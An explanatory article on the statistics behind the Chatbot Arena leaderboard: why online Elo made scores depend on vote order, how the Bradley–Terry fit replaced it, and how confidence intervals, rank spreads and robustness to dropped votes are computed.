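# Chatbot Arena's change from online Elo to Bradley–Terry scores with bootstrap confidence intervals

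## How Chatbot Arena first rated models, and why the order of votes mattered

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chat models by user votes. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate a number for each model, called its Arena score, and ranks the models by score on a leaderboard. When the site opened in spring 2023, LMSYS, the research group that ran it, calculated the scores with online Elo, a version of the system chess federations use to rate players. Online Elo processes the results one at a time and adjusts two ratings after each, so the same votes give different ratings if they are processed in a different order. This property suits chess but is a problem for rating chat models. In December 2023, LMSYS replaced online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model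 of paired contests, which it fitted to all the votes together, though people still call the scores "Elo".

### Battles and votes

The Arena calls each comparison a battle. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), the group at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego behind the site, explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to grade on the same scale. Users write whatever prompts they like, can continue the conversation for several turns before voting, and can press "tie" or "both are bad" if neither answer wins. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and LMSYS counts only votes cast while the names were hidden.

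LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), reported about 4,700 valid votes from the first week on nine open models. Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had trained, came first with 1169 points, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B came last with 858.

Ranking models by their number of wins would have been unfair, because a model that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often than an equally good model that meets strong ones. The Arena's pairings were uneven from the start because LMSYS first matched models it expected to be close, then switched to random pairing, and added one of the nine models late in the week. They were still uneven months later. *LLMのイロレーティング2* ("Elo ratings of LLMs, 2"), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, found 1,155 battles between Koala-13B and Vicuna-13B in the votes LMSYS had released up to 17 July 2023, but none between StableLM and the newer Vicuna-33B. Ranking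 two models that have never met requires an assumption about how results against shared opponents carry over. LMSYS wanted a system that could do this for many models, place a newcomer after relatively few battles and put all the models in a single order, which Elo seemed to offer.

### The Elo calculation

Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, date the system to 1959, when the physicist Arpad Elo developed it for chess. It has two formulas. The first turns a difference in ratings into a prediction:

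E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the current ratings of models A and B, and E_A is A's expected score, which is its chance of winning if ties are impossible. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. In the first table, Vicuna led StableLM by 311 points, so it was expected to win about 86% of their battles.

The second formula corrects the rating once the result is in:

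new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is the actual score: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for a tie. (LMSYS's code also counted "both are bad" as a tie.) K, the K-factor, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. A win earns more points the less expected it was. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Because E_A depends on the ratings at the time of the battle, the order of results matters. With K = 32, a common value in chess, and both models starting at 1000, a win for A in the first battle moves A to 1016 and B to 984. A is now the favorite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points if B wins the second battle. A finishes at about 998.5 and B at about 1001.5. If A had lost first and won second, A would have finished at about 1001.5 and B at about 998.5, so the model that won last finishes ahead even though each has one win.

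In chess, recent games are meant to count for more than old ones, because players improve and decline. Online Elo does this without storing any history, since each update needs only the two current ratings and the result. How quickly old games lose influence depends on K, which FIDE, the world chess federation, sets at 40 for a new player's first 30 games, 20 for players under 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached that level.

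Choosing K was awkward for the Arena. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog tutorial that reproduces the code from LMSYS's public notebook, gives K = 4, a small value meant to keep ratings steady and less tied to recent battles. Between evenly matched models, one extra rating point raises the expected score by about 0.0014, so each battle removes a fraction K × 0.0014 of the rating's error, or a little under 0.6% with K = 4. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, a new model closes half the distance to its proper rating in about 120 battles, compared with about 15 at K = 32. But the influence of old votes decays at the same rate. If K were large enough to place a new model quickly, a few dozen recent votes would decide the rating of a model that has thousands. Making K small enough for thousands of votes to count would keep a new model near 1000 for weeks.

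### What reordering did to the rankings

Even with K as small as 4, the order of the votes mattered. *LLMのイロレーティング2* reran LMSYS's Elo code on the July 2023 votes, first in their original order, then shuffled, and then with other values of K. The results for the two leading models were as follows.

| Run | Claude-v1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of casting, K = 4 | 1201 | 1185 |
| Shuffled, K = 4, first run | 1182 | 1217 |
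| Shuffled, K = 4, second run | 1169 | 1201 |
| Shuffled, K = 4, third run | 1194 | 1203 |
| Order of casting, K = 2 | 1176 | 1176 |
| Order of casting, K = 8 | 1230 | 1191 |
| Order of casting, K = 16 | 1262 | 1197 |

Claude-v1 leads when the votes are processed in their original order, and its lead grows with K, but GPT-4 leads by 9 to 35 points in all three shuffles. GPT-4 had also won their direct battles, 175 to 118, with 155 ties of either kind. The most likely explanation is that Claude-v1 did well shortly before the cutoff. Each model had around 6,000 battles in the file, but at K = 4 the final rating depends mostly on the last few hundred. The post also raises the possibility that one of the models may have changed in the meantime, in which case the late votes would reflect a real difference rather than luck. Online Elo provides no way to distinguish these explanations. A smaller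 K would not have solved the problem, because ratings then take longer to settle. In the post's simulation of 22 models and 20,000 battles, ratings had only just settled with K = 4 and had not settled with K = 2.

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reports a similar demonstration from a 2024 version of LMSYS's own notebook, in which processing the votes in reverse order moved first place from a Gemini 1.5 Pro preview to GPT-4o.

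The fullest test from this period was *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Cohere and its research lab. The researchers simulated 1,000 battles between two models with a fixed chance of winning, then repeatedly shuffled the results and recalculated both ratings from a starting value of 1400. When the better model won 60% of the time, its rating stayed clearly ahead whatever the order. When it won 51% of the time, the two ratings kept crossing and the weaker model could easily finish on top, so a single ordering was close to useless. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the result more stable.

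The team also varied K from 1 to 64. In a single ordering, a larger K made wrong rankings of closely matched models more common. When they averaged over 100 orderings, larger values did better because they separated the models sooner and the averaging removed the noise. Very small values could misrank models even after averaging. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A and C never met. With K = 1, the average over 100 orderings put C above B, 1361 to 1343, because B had lost points to A and the updates were too slow to lower C's rating in turn. With K = 16, the averages were in the right order, though B led C by only 8 points.

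Human votes on 400 prompts, excluding ties, showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat a smaller version of the same model 64% to 36% and ranked above it under every setting. Two versions of Dolly split their votes 51% to 49%, and their ratings were volatile until the team averaged them over 100 orderings of the votes. Boubdir and colleagues therefore recommended routinely reordering the votes at least 100 times.

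Shuffling the votes and averaging the ratings removes the effect of vote order from one fixed set of results, but it can't show whether those results were lucky. If a model's true win rate is 51%, it will still lose more often than it wins in about one in four sets of 1,000 battles. In those cases, averaging over more orderings will converge on the wrong answer.

### The 1,000 reorderings

LMSYS had already adopted a similar remedy. According to its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* post, which announced the move to Bradley–Terry, the team first tried to tune K, then settled on shuffling the votes and taking scores from 1,000 "permutations" of them. The post cites the Cohere work as having observed the same steadying effect.

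The code varied which votes counted as well as their order. A copy of LMSYS's rating script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, includes both the old method and the new one. In each round, the old method draws as many votes as the full data set contains, at random and with replacement, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It then runs online Elo through the drawn votes with K = 4, starting every model at 1000. The default is 1,000 rounds, and a model's score is the median of its final ratings. Drawing with replacement in this way is called the bootstrap, a general technique for estimating uncertainty.

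This method worked for estimating scores. The last votes counted have the most influence, and each round ends with a different set of them, so taking the median over 1,000 rounds removes most of the effect of vote order. LMSYS found the scores stable and could still place new models quickly.

LMSYS also used these rounds to compute the leaderboard's confidence intervals, which were meant to show how precisely the votes determined each score. Each interval covered the middle 95% of a model's 1,000 final ratings. In December, LMSYS acknowledged that these intervals were "too wide" and were in effect intervals for the original online Elo ratings. They showed how much the rating from a single pass through the votes could vary, but the published score was the median of 1,000 passes and varied far less.

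More votes would not have fixed this either. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe online Elo as gradient descent with a fixed step size. Each battle moves the ratings in the direction that makes its result more probable, and because K is constant, the steps never get smaller. The ratings approach the true strengths and then keep fluctuating around them. For a version of Elo that caps extreme values, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove an upper bound on the variance of the settled ratings that depends on the step size but not on the number of games. Cortez and Tossounian prove for ordinary Elo that, when K is small, the typical distance between ratings and true strengths is at most proportional to the square root of K. Their simulations suggest that the distance does shrink at that rate, in which case halving it would require cutting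 K to a quarter. In a later technical note, Arena (the platform's current name) wrote that the benefit and the drawback of an online score is that "it never converges".

As a rough calculation, suppose a model plays evenly matched opponents whose ratings have settled, with no ties. The Arena's K = 4 then gives its rating a lasting standard deviation of about 19 points, or a 95% range of about 37 points either side. A fit that weighed every vote equally would reach that precision with some 350 votes. Vicuna-33B had 11,671 by December 2023, so resampling the votes accounts for only about 3% of the variance between bootstrap rounds, and nearly all the rest comes from the order in which the updating rule processed them. A model with 2,000 votes would have had an interval almost the same width as Vicuna-33B's.

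## The Bradley–Terry fit and its effect on the rankings

When LMSYS announced the switch, it gave two reasons why the Arena did not need a rating rule designed for chess. The first was that chess results come from separate tournaments around the world, while LMSYS had every vote in one place and could use them all at once. The second, the static-performance assumption, was that most chat models stay the same after training, so an old vote is as good evidence as a new one. But LMSYS noted that a company can change a model it hosts without telling anyone, and it tried to tie each entry to a specific version.

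Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that best explain the votes, assuming each language model has one fixed strength. The method is older than Elo's system. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### The likelihood and the regression

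The model uses the same win-probability formula as online Elo, but the ratings R_A and R_B are now fixed unknowns instead of running totals. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with:

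log L = Σ [ S × ln E + (1 − S) × ln(1 − E) ]

The sum runs over all battles. E is the probability that the first model wins, and S is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the votes cannot change the scores. The function also has no local maximum below its highest value, so the calculation cannot get stuck at one.

Standard software can find the maximum because the problem is a logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row contains +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second model's column and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome to predict is whether the first model won. The regression finds one coefficient per column, and the first model's coefficient minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that the first model wins. LMSYS's code omits the usual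 constant term, which would add the same amount to the first-listed model's log-odds in every battle.

To get numbers that look like chess ratings, the code enters ln 10 (about 2.3) in place of 1, so that a difference of 1 between two coefficients means odds of ten to one. It then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) calls this step "purely cosmetic" because it leaves every prediction unchanged.

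The overall level of the scores is arbitrary because the formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 50 points to every model's score does not change the likelihood, so the scale has to be anchored by convention. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS fixes one model's coefficient at zero. Its rating script instead shifted all the scores so that Llama-13B, an early open model from Meta, had 800. A score of 1150 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores on the same leaderboard.

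A model that has won all its battles has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always makes its record more probable. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for an optional penalty on large coefficients, which keeps such scores finite. By March 2024 the main leaderboard had enough votes to do without the penalty. That spring a Hugging Face user, eduagarcia, asked in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* why the published scores differed slightly from the notebook's. A maintainer traced the difference to how soon the software stopped searching for the best-fitting scores in an unpenalized regression on 511,252 battles. A stricter stopping rule moved each of the top five scores by less than half a point. By comparison, GPT-4's online Elo rating had varied by 16 points from one shuffle of the July 2023 votes to another.

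### An Elo update as one step of the fit

One way to find the maximum is to keep moving the scores in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest. For a single battle between A and B, the slope with respect to A's score is

(ln 10 / 400) × (S_A − E_A)

Apart from the constant in front, this is the Elo correction. An Elo update is one gradient ascent step on the log-likelihood of a single vote, and K sets the step size. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) derive the same result in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* and base their defense of Elo on it.

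The two methods share a formula for win probability but estimate the models' strengths differently. Online Elo updates the scores after each vote and never returns to that vote. The Bradley–Terry fit evaluates all the votes at the same set of scores, adjusts the scores, and repeats until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. LMSYS labeled the new scores "MLE Elo", for maximum likelihood estimation, which helps explain why the old name survived.

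### An example with three models

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. The A–B record is about 7.5 times as probable with that gap as with equal scores. Anchoring B at 1000 puts A at about 1070 and C at about 930. A then leads C by about 140 points, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the fit predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

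The Bradley–Terry fit ranks models that have never been compared directly by multiplying odds along a chain of shared opponents. In the Cohere simulation, slow Elo updates ranked C above B, although B won 51% of their battles. At the same win rates, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B 7 points above C.

The 69% figure is the model's prediction, and later votes may contradict it. Suppose A and C meet 100 times and win 50 each. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit shrinks both gaps to about 23 points, which predicts that A beats B 53% of the time and C 57% of the time. A's predicted total of 110 wins matches its actual total, but the predictions for the individual pairs are all wrong.

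### Ties

The formula does not cover ties, which are common in the Arena. LMSYS kept its rule from online Elo, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. Because logistic regression software normally accepts only wins and losses, the first version of the code duplicates every vote, so a win becomes two wins and a tie becomes one win for each side. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reproduces a later version that does the same thing with far fewer rows. This version adds up the results for each pair of models, with two points for a win and one point to each side for a tie, and uses the totals as weights in the regression.

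Counting ties as half-wins narrows the gaps between scores. In the July 2023 votes, GPT-4 had 175 wins, 118 losses and 155 ties in direct battles with Claude-v1. These results imply a lead of 68 points if the ties are left out and 44 points if they count as half-wins. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 56%, but GPT-4 won only 39% of the battles outright, lost 26% and tied 35%. Two models that never tied and split their votes 56 to 44 would have nearly the same gap.

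Ameli and colleagues argue that ties need parameters of their own. They analyzed 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models, collected up to September 2024, of which 20.4% were ties. They began with two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a voter declares a tie when the perceived difference between two competitors is below a threshold. Davidson's 1970 version makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. Both use one tie parameter for all pairs, and they fitted the Arena's ties badly, with errors above 10%.

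The team solved this by letting the tie parameter vary between pairs, as a sum of contributions from the two models. The number of "factors" controls how flexible these contributions are. The table shows the results for the Rao–Kupper version. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of ties for a pair, weighted towards frequently compared pairs. The two error columns can't be compared with each other because the held-out votes were only a tenth of the data.

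| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Error on all votes, used for fitting | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Ten factors halved the error on held-out votes. Twenty factors fitted the original votes more closely but barely outperformed a single parameter on the held-out votes, which is a sign of overfitting. On a second measure, which gives every pair equal weight, ten factors did no better than a single parameter, but a Davidson model with one factor did better than the original Davidson model on both measures.

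The half-win rule can't predict ties, so Ameli and colleagues have a good case against it if the aim is to predict votes. (Its errors on wins and losses look smaller than those of the tie models, but it predicts only two outcomes instead of three.) The choice hardly affects the rankings, however. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 variants, including the Arena's own method. Any two variants agreed on at least 98% of pairs of models, and the top places were stable. The disagreements came mainly from a separate extension that allows for correlations between models' performances, and much less from the treatment of ties.

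### What changed on the leaderboard

Replacing online Elo also had little effect on the rankings. LMSYS, which had collected more than 130,000 votes by December 2023, found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same order. Both methods adjust ratings to increase the same likelihood, so the median of 1,000 Elo passes over shuffled votes should be close to the maximum that the Bradley–Terry fit finds directly. Shuffling had already prevented online Elo from tracking changes in a model's performance, because recent votes were no more likely than old ones to be processed last. The published scores had therefore depended on the assumption that each model's performance was constant before LMSYS made that assumption explicit.

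The more visible change was that LMSYS gave each version of a model its own entry, to meet the assumption that a model's performance is static. On June 27, 2023, OpenAI's service had automatically switched from the March version of GPT-4, GPT-4-0314, to the June version, GPT-4-0613, and the Arena had combined the votes for both under one name. Listed separately, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of 57% for the older version. GPT-3.5-Turbo had gone through a similar update, but its two versions were almost level, at 1106 for March and 1112 for June.

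LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the GPT-4 gap. The Arena's users, their prompts or their voting habits might have changed after July. The comparison might be unfair because GPT-4-0314 had left the Arena in June and never faced the models that arrived later. Or users might really prefer the older version. The Bradley–Terry fit can't separate these explanations by itself, because it treats votes from May and November as if they came from the same population of users and prompts.

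To test GPT-4-0314 against its successor, GPT-4-0613, LMSYS brought it back and included direct battles between the two. After 1,000 new votes, GPT-4-0314's win rates were holding up. It also scored higher on a later leaderboard in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, with 1185 from 33,499 votes, compared with 1158 from 51,860 for GPT-4-0613. That leaderboard dates from about late March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

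The gap had fallen to 27 points, equivalent to an expected score of about 54% for the older version. Most of the older version's votes probably date from after its return, since the July 2023 file contained only about 6,000 battles for GPT-4. By March, the two versions had therefore faced largely the same users and many of the same opponents. Most likely, changes in users or opponents exaggerated the original gap, and users did slightly prefer the older version. GPT-4-0314 was still ahead in the September 2024 data that Ameli and colleagues analyzed.

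### The case for online Elo

Splitting an entry only works if someone knows that the model has changed. If a company changes a hosted model without announcing it, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a single score that blends the old and new versions, and a long voting history makes that score slow to change. Online Elo, which processes votes in the order users cast them, would reflect the change much sooner.

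Tang and colleagues make a broader case for online Elo based on regret, which is how much worse a method's predictions are over a whole sequence of games than those of the best fixed ratings chosen after seeing every result. For Elo, those ratings are the Bradley–Terry fit to the full sequence. They show that, with N players and T games, Elo's average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), even if strengths drift, strong players mostly meet each other, or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With enough games, online Elo will therefore predict results about as well as the Bradley–Terry fit would have in hindsight, or better.

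This guarantee is weak for the Arena. It requires steps that shrink over time, but the Arena kept K constant. It is also loose, since the paper's constants give a bound of about 0.2 on the average regret for 129 models and 1.49 million votes. On the same scale, guessing 50–50 every time has a loss of 0.693, and Elo's loss on the Arena votes was 0.661. If the drift is large, the best fixed ratings may also predict poorly, so matching them would not mean that Elo predicts well.

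The experiments are more persuasive. Tang and colleagues used several rating systems to predict each Arena vote from the votes before it, and Elo did about as well as the four alternatives, including one that keeps a separate win rate for every pair of models. In simulations of 1,000 players whose strengths changed over time and who met opponents of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while a system with several numbers per player became much worse. But all of these systems were online, and the paper uses the Bradley–Terry fit only as a benchmark in hindsight, so it doesn't show that Elo updates would predict future votes better than a Bradley–Terry model regularly refitted to all past votes.

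Online Elo also shares the fit's weaknesses when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players in which player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, and player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time. Multiplying the odds along this chain puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, and more games between the same pairs will not correct the error. Online Elo with very small steps reaches the same wrong order.

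A rating method can allow for drift without returning to vote-by-vote updates. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* describes one such method, whole-history rating, which uses all the results together but lets each player's strength change over time. The tutorial argues that chat models are stable enough after training to make this unnecessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues used online updates for RedTeam Arena, where players can improve with practice. That project ranks models, human players and target phrases together. For the main leaderboards, LMArena calculates scores with its open-source package *Arena-Rank*, which still uses the Bradley–Terry model.

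## Confidence intervals, from the bootstrap to closed-form formulas

An Arena score is an estimate from a sample of votes, so a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The leaderboard shows this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Vote order does not affect the Bradley–Terry fit, so when LMSYS applied the bootstrap to it in December 2023, the intervals began to reflect the amount of evidence for each score.

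### Redrawing the votes

The bootstrap treats the recorded votes as representative of all the votes users might have cast. In each round, LMSYS still resampled the battles with replacement, but now fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the sample instead of running Elo updates on it. Each model's interval was again the middle 95% of its scores across the rounds.

If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A is about 70 points ahead. In the middle 95% of redrawn samples, A has between 50 and 69 wins, which correspond to leads of 0 and 139 points. The margin of error is therefore about 70 points, as large as the lead, so 100 votes are barely enough to show that A is better. If A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, the estimated lead is the same but the margin of error is only 22 points.

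With two models and no ties, a formula gives nearly the same margins without any redrawing:

margin = 1.96 × (400 / ln 10) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of votes and p is the share that A won. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

LMSYS found that newly added models now had visibly wider intervals than the others. In its December 2023 table, PPLX-7B-Online had 1,041 votes and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 15,974. If their opponents were about equally well matched, the formula implies that PPLX-7B-Online's interval was roughly four times as wide.

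The leaderboard still shows this pattern. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 1504 ± 11 in early September, when it had 2,906 votes. By November 18, Arena listed the model at 1502 ± 5 with 20,511 votes. The margin would be about 4 under the square-root rule alone, but a model's score also depends on its opponents' scores, which have their own errors.

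### The sandwich formula

In its March 2024 paper, LMSYS compared the bootstrap with the sandwich interval, which needs only one fit. The sandwich formula combines two quantities. The first, H, is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that even small changes to the scores would make the votes much less probable, so the votes determine the scores precisely. The second, J, measures how far individual results fall from the model's predictions. For two models, these are

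H = n × E × (1 − E)  and  J = Σ (S − E)²

where E is the fitted expected score and S is the result of each vote. The variance of the score gap, in log-odds, is J / H². With many models, H and J become matrices and the variance becomes H⁻¹ J H⁻¹. The name comes from the position of J between two copies of H⁻¹.

If A has 60 wins and 40 losses, H and J are both 24, and the margin is 70 points, as before. If A instead has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, its expected score is still 0.6 when ties count as half-wins, so the gap is still 70 points and H is still 24. Most results now fall close to the prediction, so J drops to 9 and the margin shrinks to 43 points. A formula for wins and losses only would have kept the margin at 70. The bootstrap also accounts for ties, because it redraws them along with the other votes.

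LMSYS cites results by Huber and White showing that the sandwich formula remains valid in large samples even when the fitted model is wrong. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, there are no true strengths to estimate, so the intervals cover the scores that would fit best if every possible vote were available. The intervals can therefore be narrow and correct for those scores even when the model's predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

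LMSYS first compared the two methods by replaying 213,576 historical votes. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap intervals in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. Both always contained the scores fitted to the full data set. This was a weak test of coverage, as LMSYS acknowledged, because those scores came from the same votes and LMSYS had widened both sets of intervals to cover all the models at once.

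LMSYS tested coverage in a simulation by drawing random strengths for a set of models, generating votes from them, and checking how often unwidened intervals contained the true strengths. Over 20 trials, coverage was close to the intended rate for every number of models tested, though the intervals were wider with more models. The bootstrap and sandwich intervals had almost identical widths. However, the simulated votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the simulation did not test whether the intervals remain accurate when that model is wrong. Accuracy in that case is the main theoretical advantage of the sandwich formula.

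LMSYS chose the sandwich intervals because they were slightly smaller in large samples. The paper describes the sandwich and bootstrap intervals as often looking identical.

### When the live leaderboard changed

Although the 2024 paper says that LMSYS had chosen to deploy sandwich intervals, the public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap for more than a year. According to the July 23, 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the intervals had come from bootstrapping "up until now", and the site had recently switched to a closed-form equation, which gives each interval directly. Arena derived the equation from the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a class that includes maximum likelihood estimates. This theorem leads to the sandwich formula.

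Arena found that the new intervals were very close to bootstrap intervals and required a fraction of the computation. The intervals on the leaderboard still became wider, because Arena simultaneously introduced an improved reweighting scheme that increased the variance of the scores.

The date fits the later release of Arena-Rank by LMArena, the company that took over the leaderboard from LMSYS. The Arena-Rank announcement lists closed-form intervals among the upgrades of "the past few months". These intervals and faster numerical software made the new code more than 30 times as fast as the old. On December 3, 2025, the interval chart on the search leaderboard of LMArena (2025) still had the old label "via Bootstrapping" in its title.

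### From intervals to ranks

Ranking models by score alone would put one model above another even if they were a point apart and the votes could not separate them. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS therefore defined an approximate rank:

rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

A model's rank is one plus the number of competitors whose whole intervals lie above its own, so several models can share first place. This rule can favor models with few votes. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed GPT-4.5 Preview sharing first place with a score of 1441 from 14,644 votes, while ChatGPT-4o ranked second with 1440 from 40,052 votes. The one-point difference may have mattered, but GPT-4.5 Preview probably also had a wider interval because it had fewer votes, which brought its upper bound closer to the leader's interval.

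LMSYS showed that if there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain their true scores, there is at least a 95% probability that no model's approximate rank is worse than its true rank. Separate 95% intervals do not meet this condition, because each has its own chance of missing the true score. For the ranking, LMSYS therefore used the chi-squared distribution to construct a joint region for all the scores. With 50 models, this correction extends each interval about 8.1 standard errors either side of the score, compared with 1.96 for a single model. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of models, would need only 3.3. Because the chi-squared correction made the intervals so conservative, LMSYS plotted them both with and without it.

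The intervals on the live leaderboard are about as wide as the formula predicts for one model at a time, so they evidently do not include this correction. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models on November 22, 2026, so about 21 of the intervals should miss the true score even if they all work as intended.

In November 2025, LMArena replaced tied ranks with a raw rank, which is a model's position by score, and a rank spread, which gives the best and worst rank it could have. LMArena calculates the best rank in the same way as the 2024 approximate rank. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above the lower end of the model's own interval. The best rank is the model's position if its true score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom of theirs, and the worst rank is its position in the reverse case.

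These are some of the entries on Arena's text leaderboard for November 18, 2026:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

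Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 1500 to 1508. Only the two Gemini models have lower ends above 1508, so Claude Fable 5's best possible rank is third. Nine other models have upper ends above 1500, so its worst possible rank is tenth. Rounding can hide whether two intervals overlap. Muse Wonder's upper end and Gemini 4 Argon's lower end both round to 1517, so readers need the unrounded figures to see that Muse Wonder could be first.

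Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank spread covered 42 places because it had few votes and many models scored near 1485. An OpenAI model with the same rounded score but 43,925 votes had a rank spread of 13–34.

### What overlapping intervals mean

Two models' intervals may overlap only because there are too few votes to tell the models apart, even if one is better. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Either model could then be better, since the true gap could be anywhere from Argon leading by 7 points to Carbon leading by 15. That range rules out a large gap, because it corresponds to an expected score for Carbon of between 49% and 52%.

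Two models' intervals can overlap even when there are enough votes to tell the models apart. Gemini 4 Argon is 11 points ahead of Muse Wonder, and their intervals just meet because their margins of 5 and 6 points also add up to 11. But if the two errors are independent, they will rarely both reach their extremes in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points. The 11-point lead is larger than that, which suggests Argon is ahead, although the rank spreads allow either model to be first. An exact margin would require the correlation between the two errors, which is available from the fit but not shown on the leaderboard.

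Arena defines a tie even more loosely, counting two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The spreads of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, so the two models count as tied even though their confidence intervals, 1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513, do not overlap.

### How few votes can change first place

A confidence interval describes how much the scores could vary if chance had produced a different set of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead asked, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, how few existing votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. They studied 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, in which GPT-4-0125-preview came first and GPT-4-1106-preview second.

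Trying every possible pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion refits, and larger sets would take far more. The team instead calculated an influence score for each vote, which approximates how much the gap between two models would change without it. They removed the votes that contributed most to the leader's lead, refitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and checked whether the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the search can miss smaller sets that would also reverse the order.

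Removing two votes was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview first. In both, it had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. Such results have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model gave them a low probability. GPT-5.1, which the team used as a judge, rated both votes as atypical of users' preferences, but that does not make them errors. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

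Two votes could decide first place only because the leaders were almost level, as their confidence intervals would already have suggested. But Huang and colleagues repeated the test with approximate ranks from bootstrap intervals, so that statistically indistinguishable models shared a place. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, brought another model into the group sharing first. Using intervals therefore does not remove the sensitivity to a few votes, although any rule with a sharp cutoff is sensitive when an interval ends close to it.

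Huang and colleagues suggest that carefully designed questions and expert judges make rankings more robust. On MT-bench, which has 80 such questions and uses expert votes, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top-ranked model. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the team also found that robustness depends on the gaps between scores. In a data set of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team.

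Random removal had much less effect than targeted removal. When the team dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Random removal drops both surprising wins and surprising losses, whose effects largely cancel, while the targeted search drops only votes that push in one direction. The bootstrap also selects votes at random, so its intervals do not measure the effect of targeted removal.

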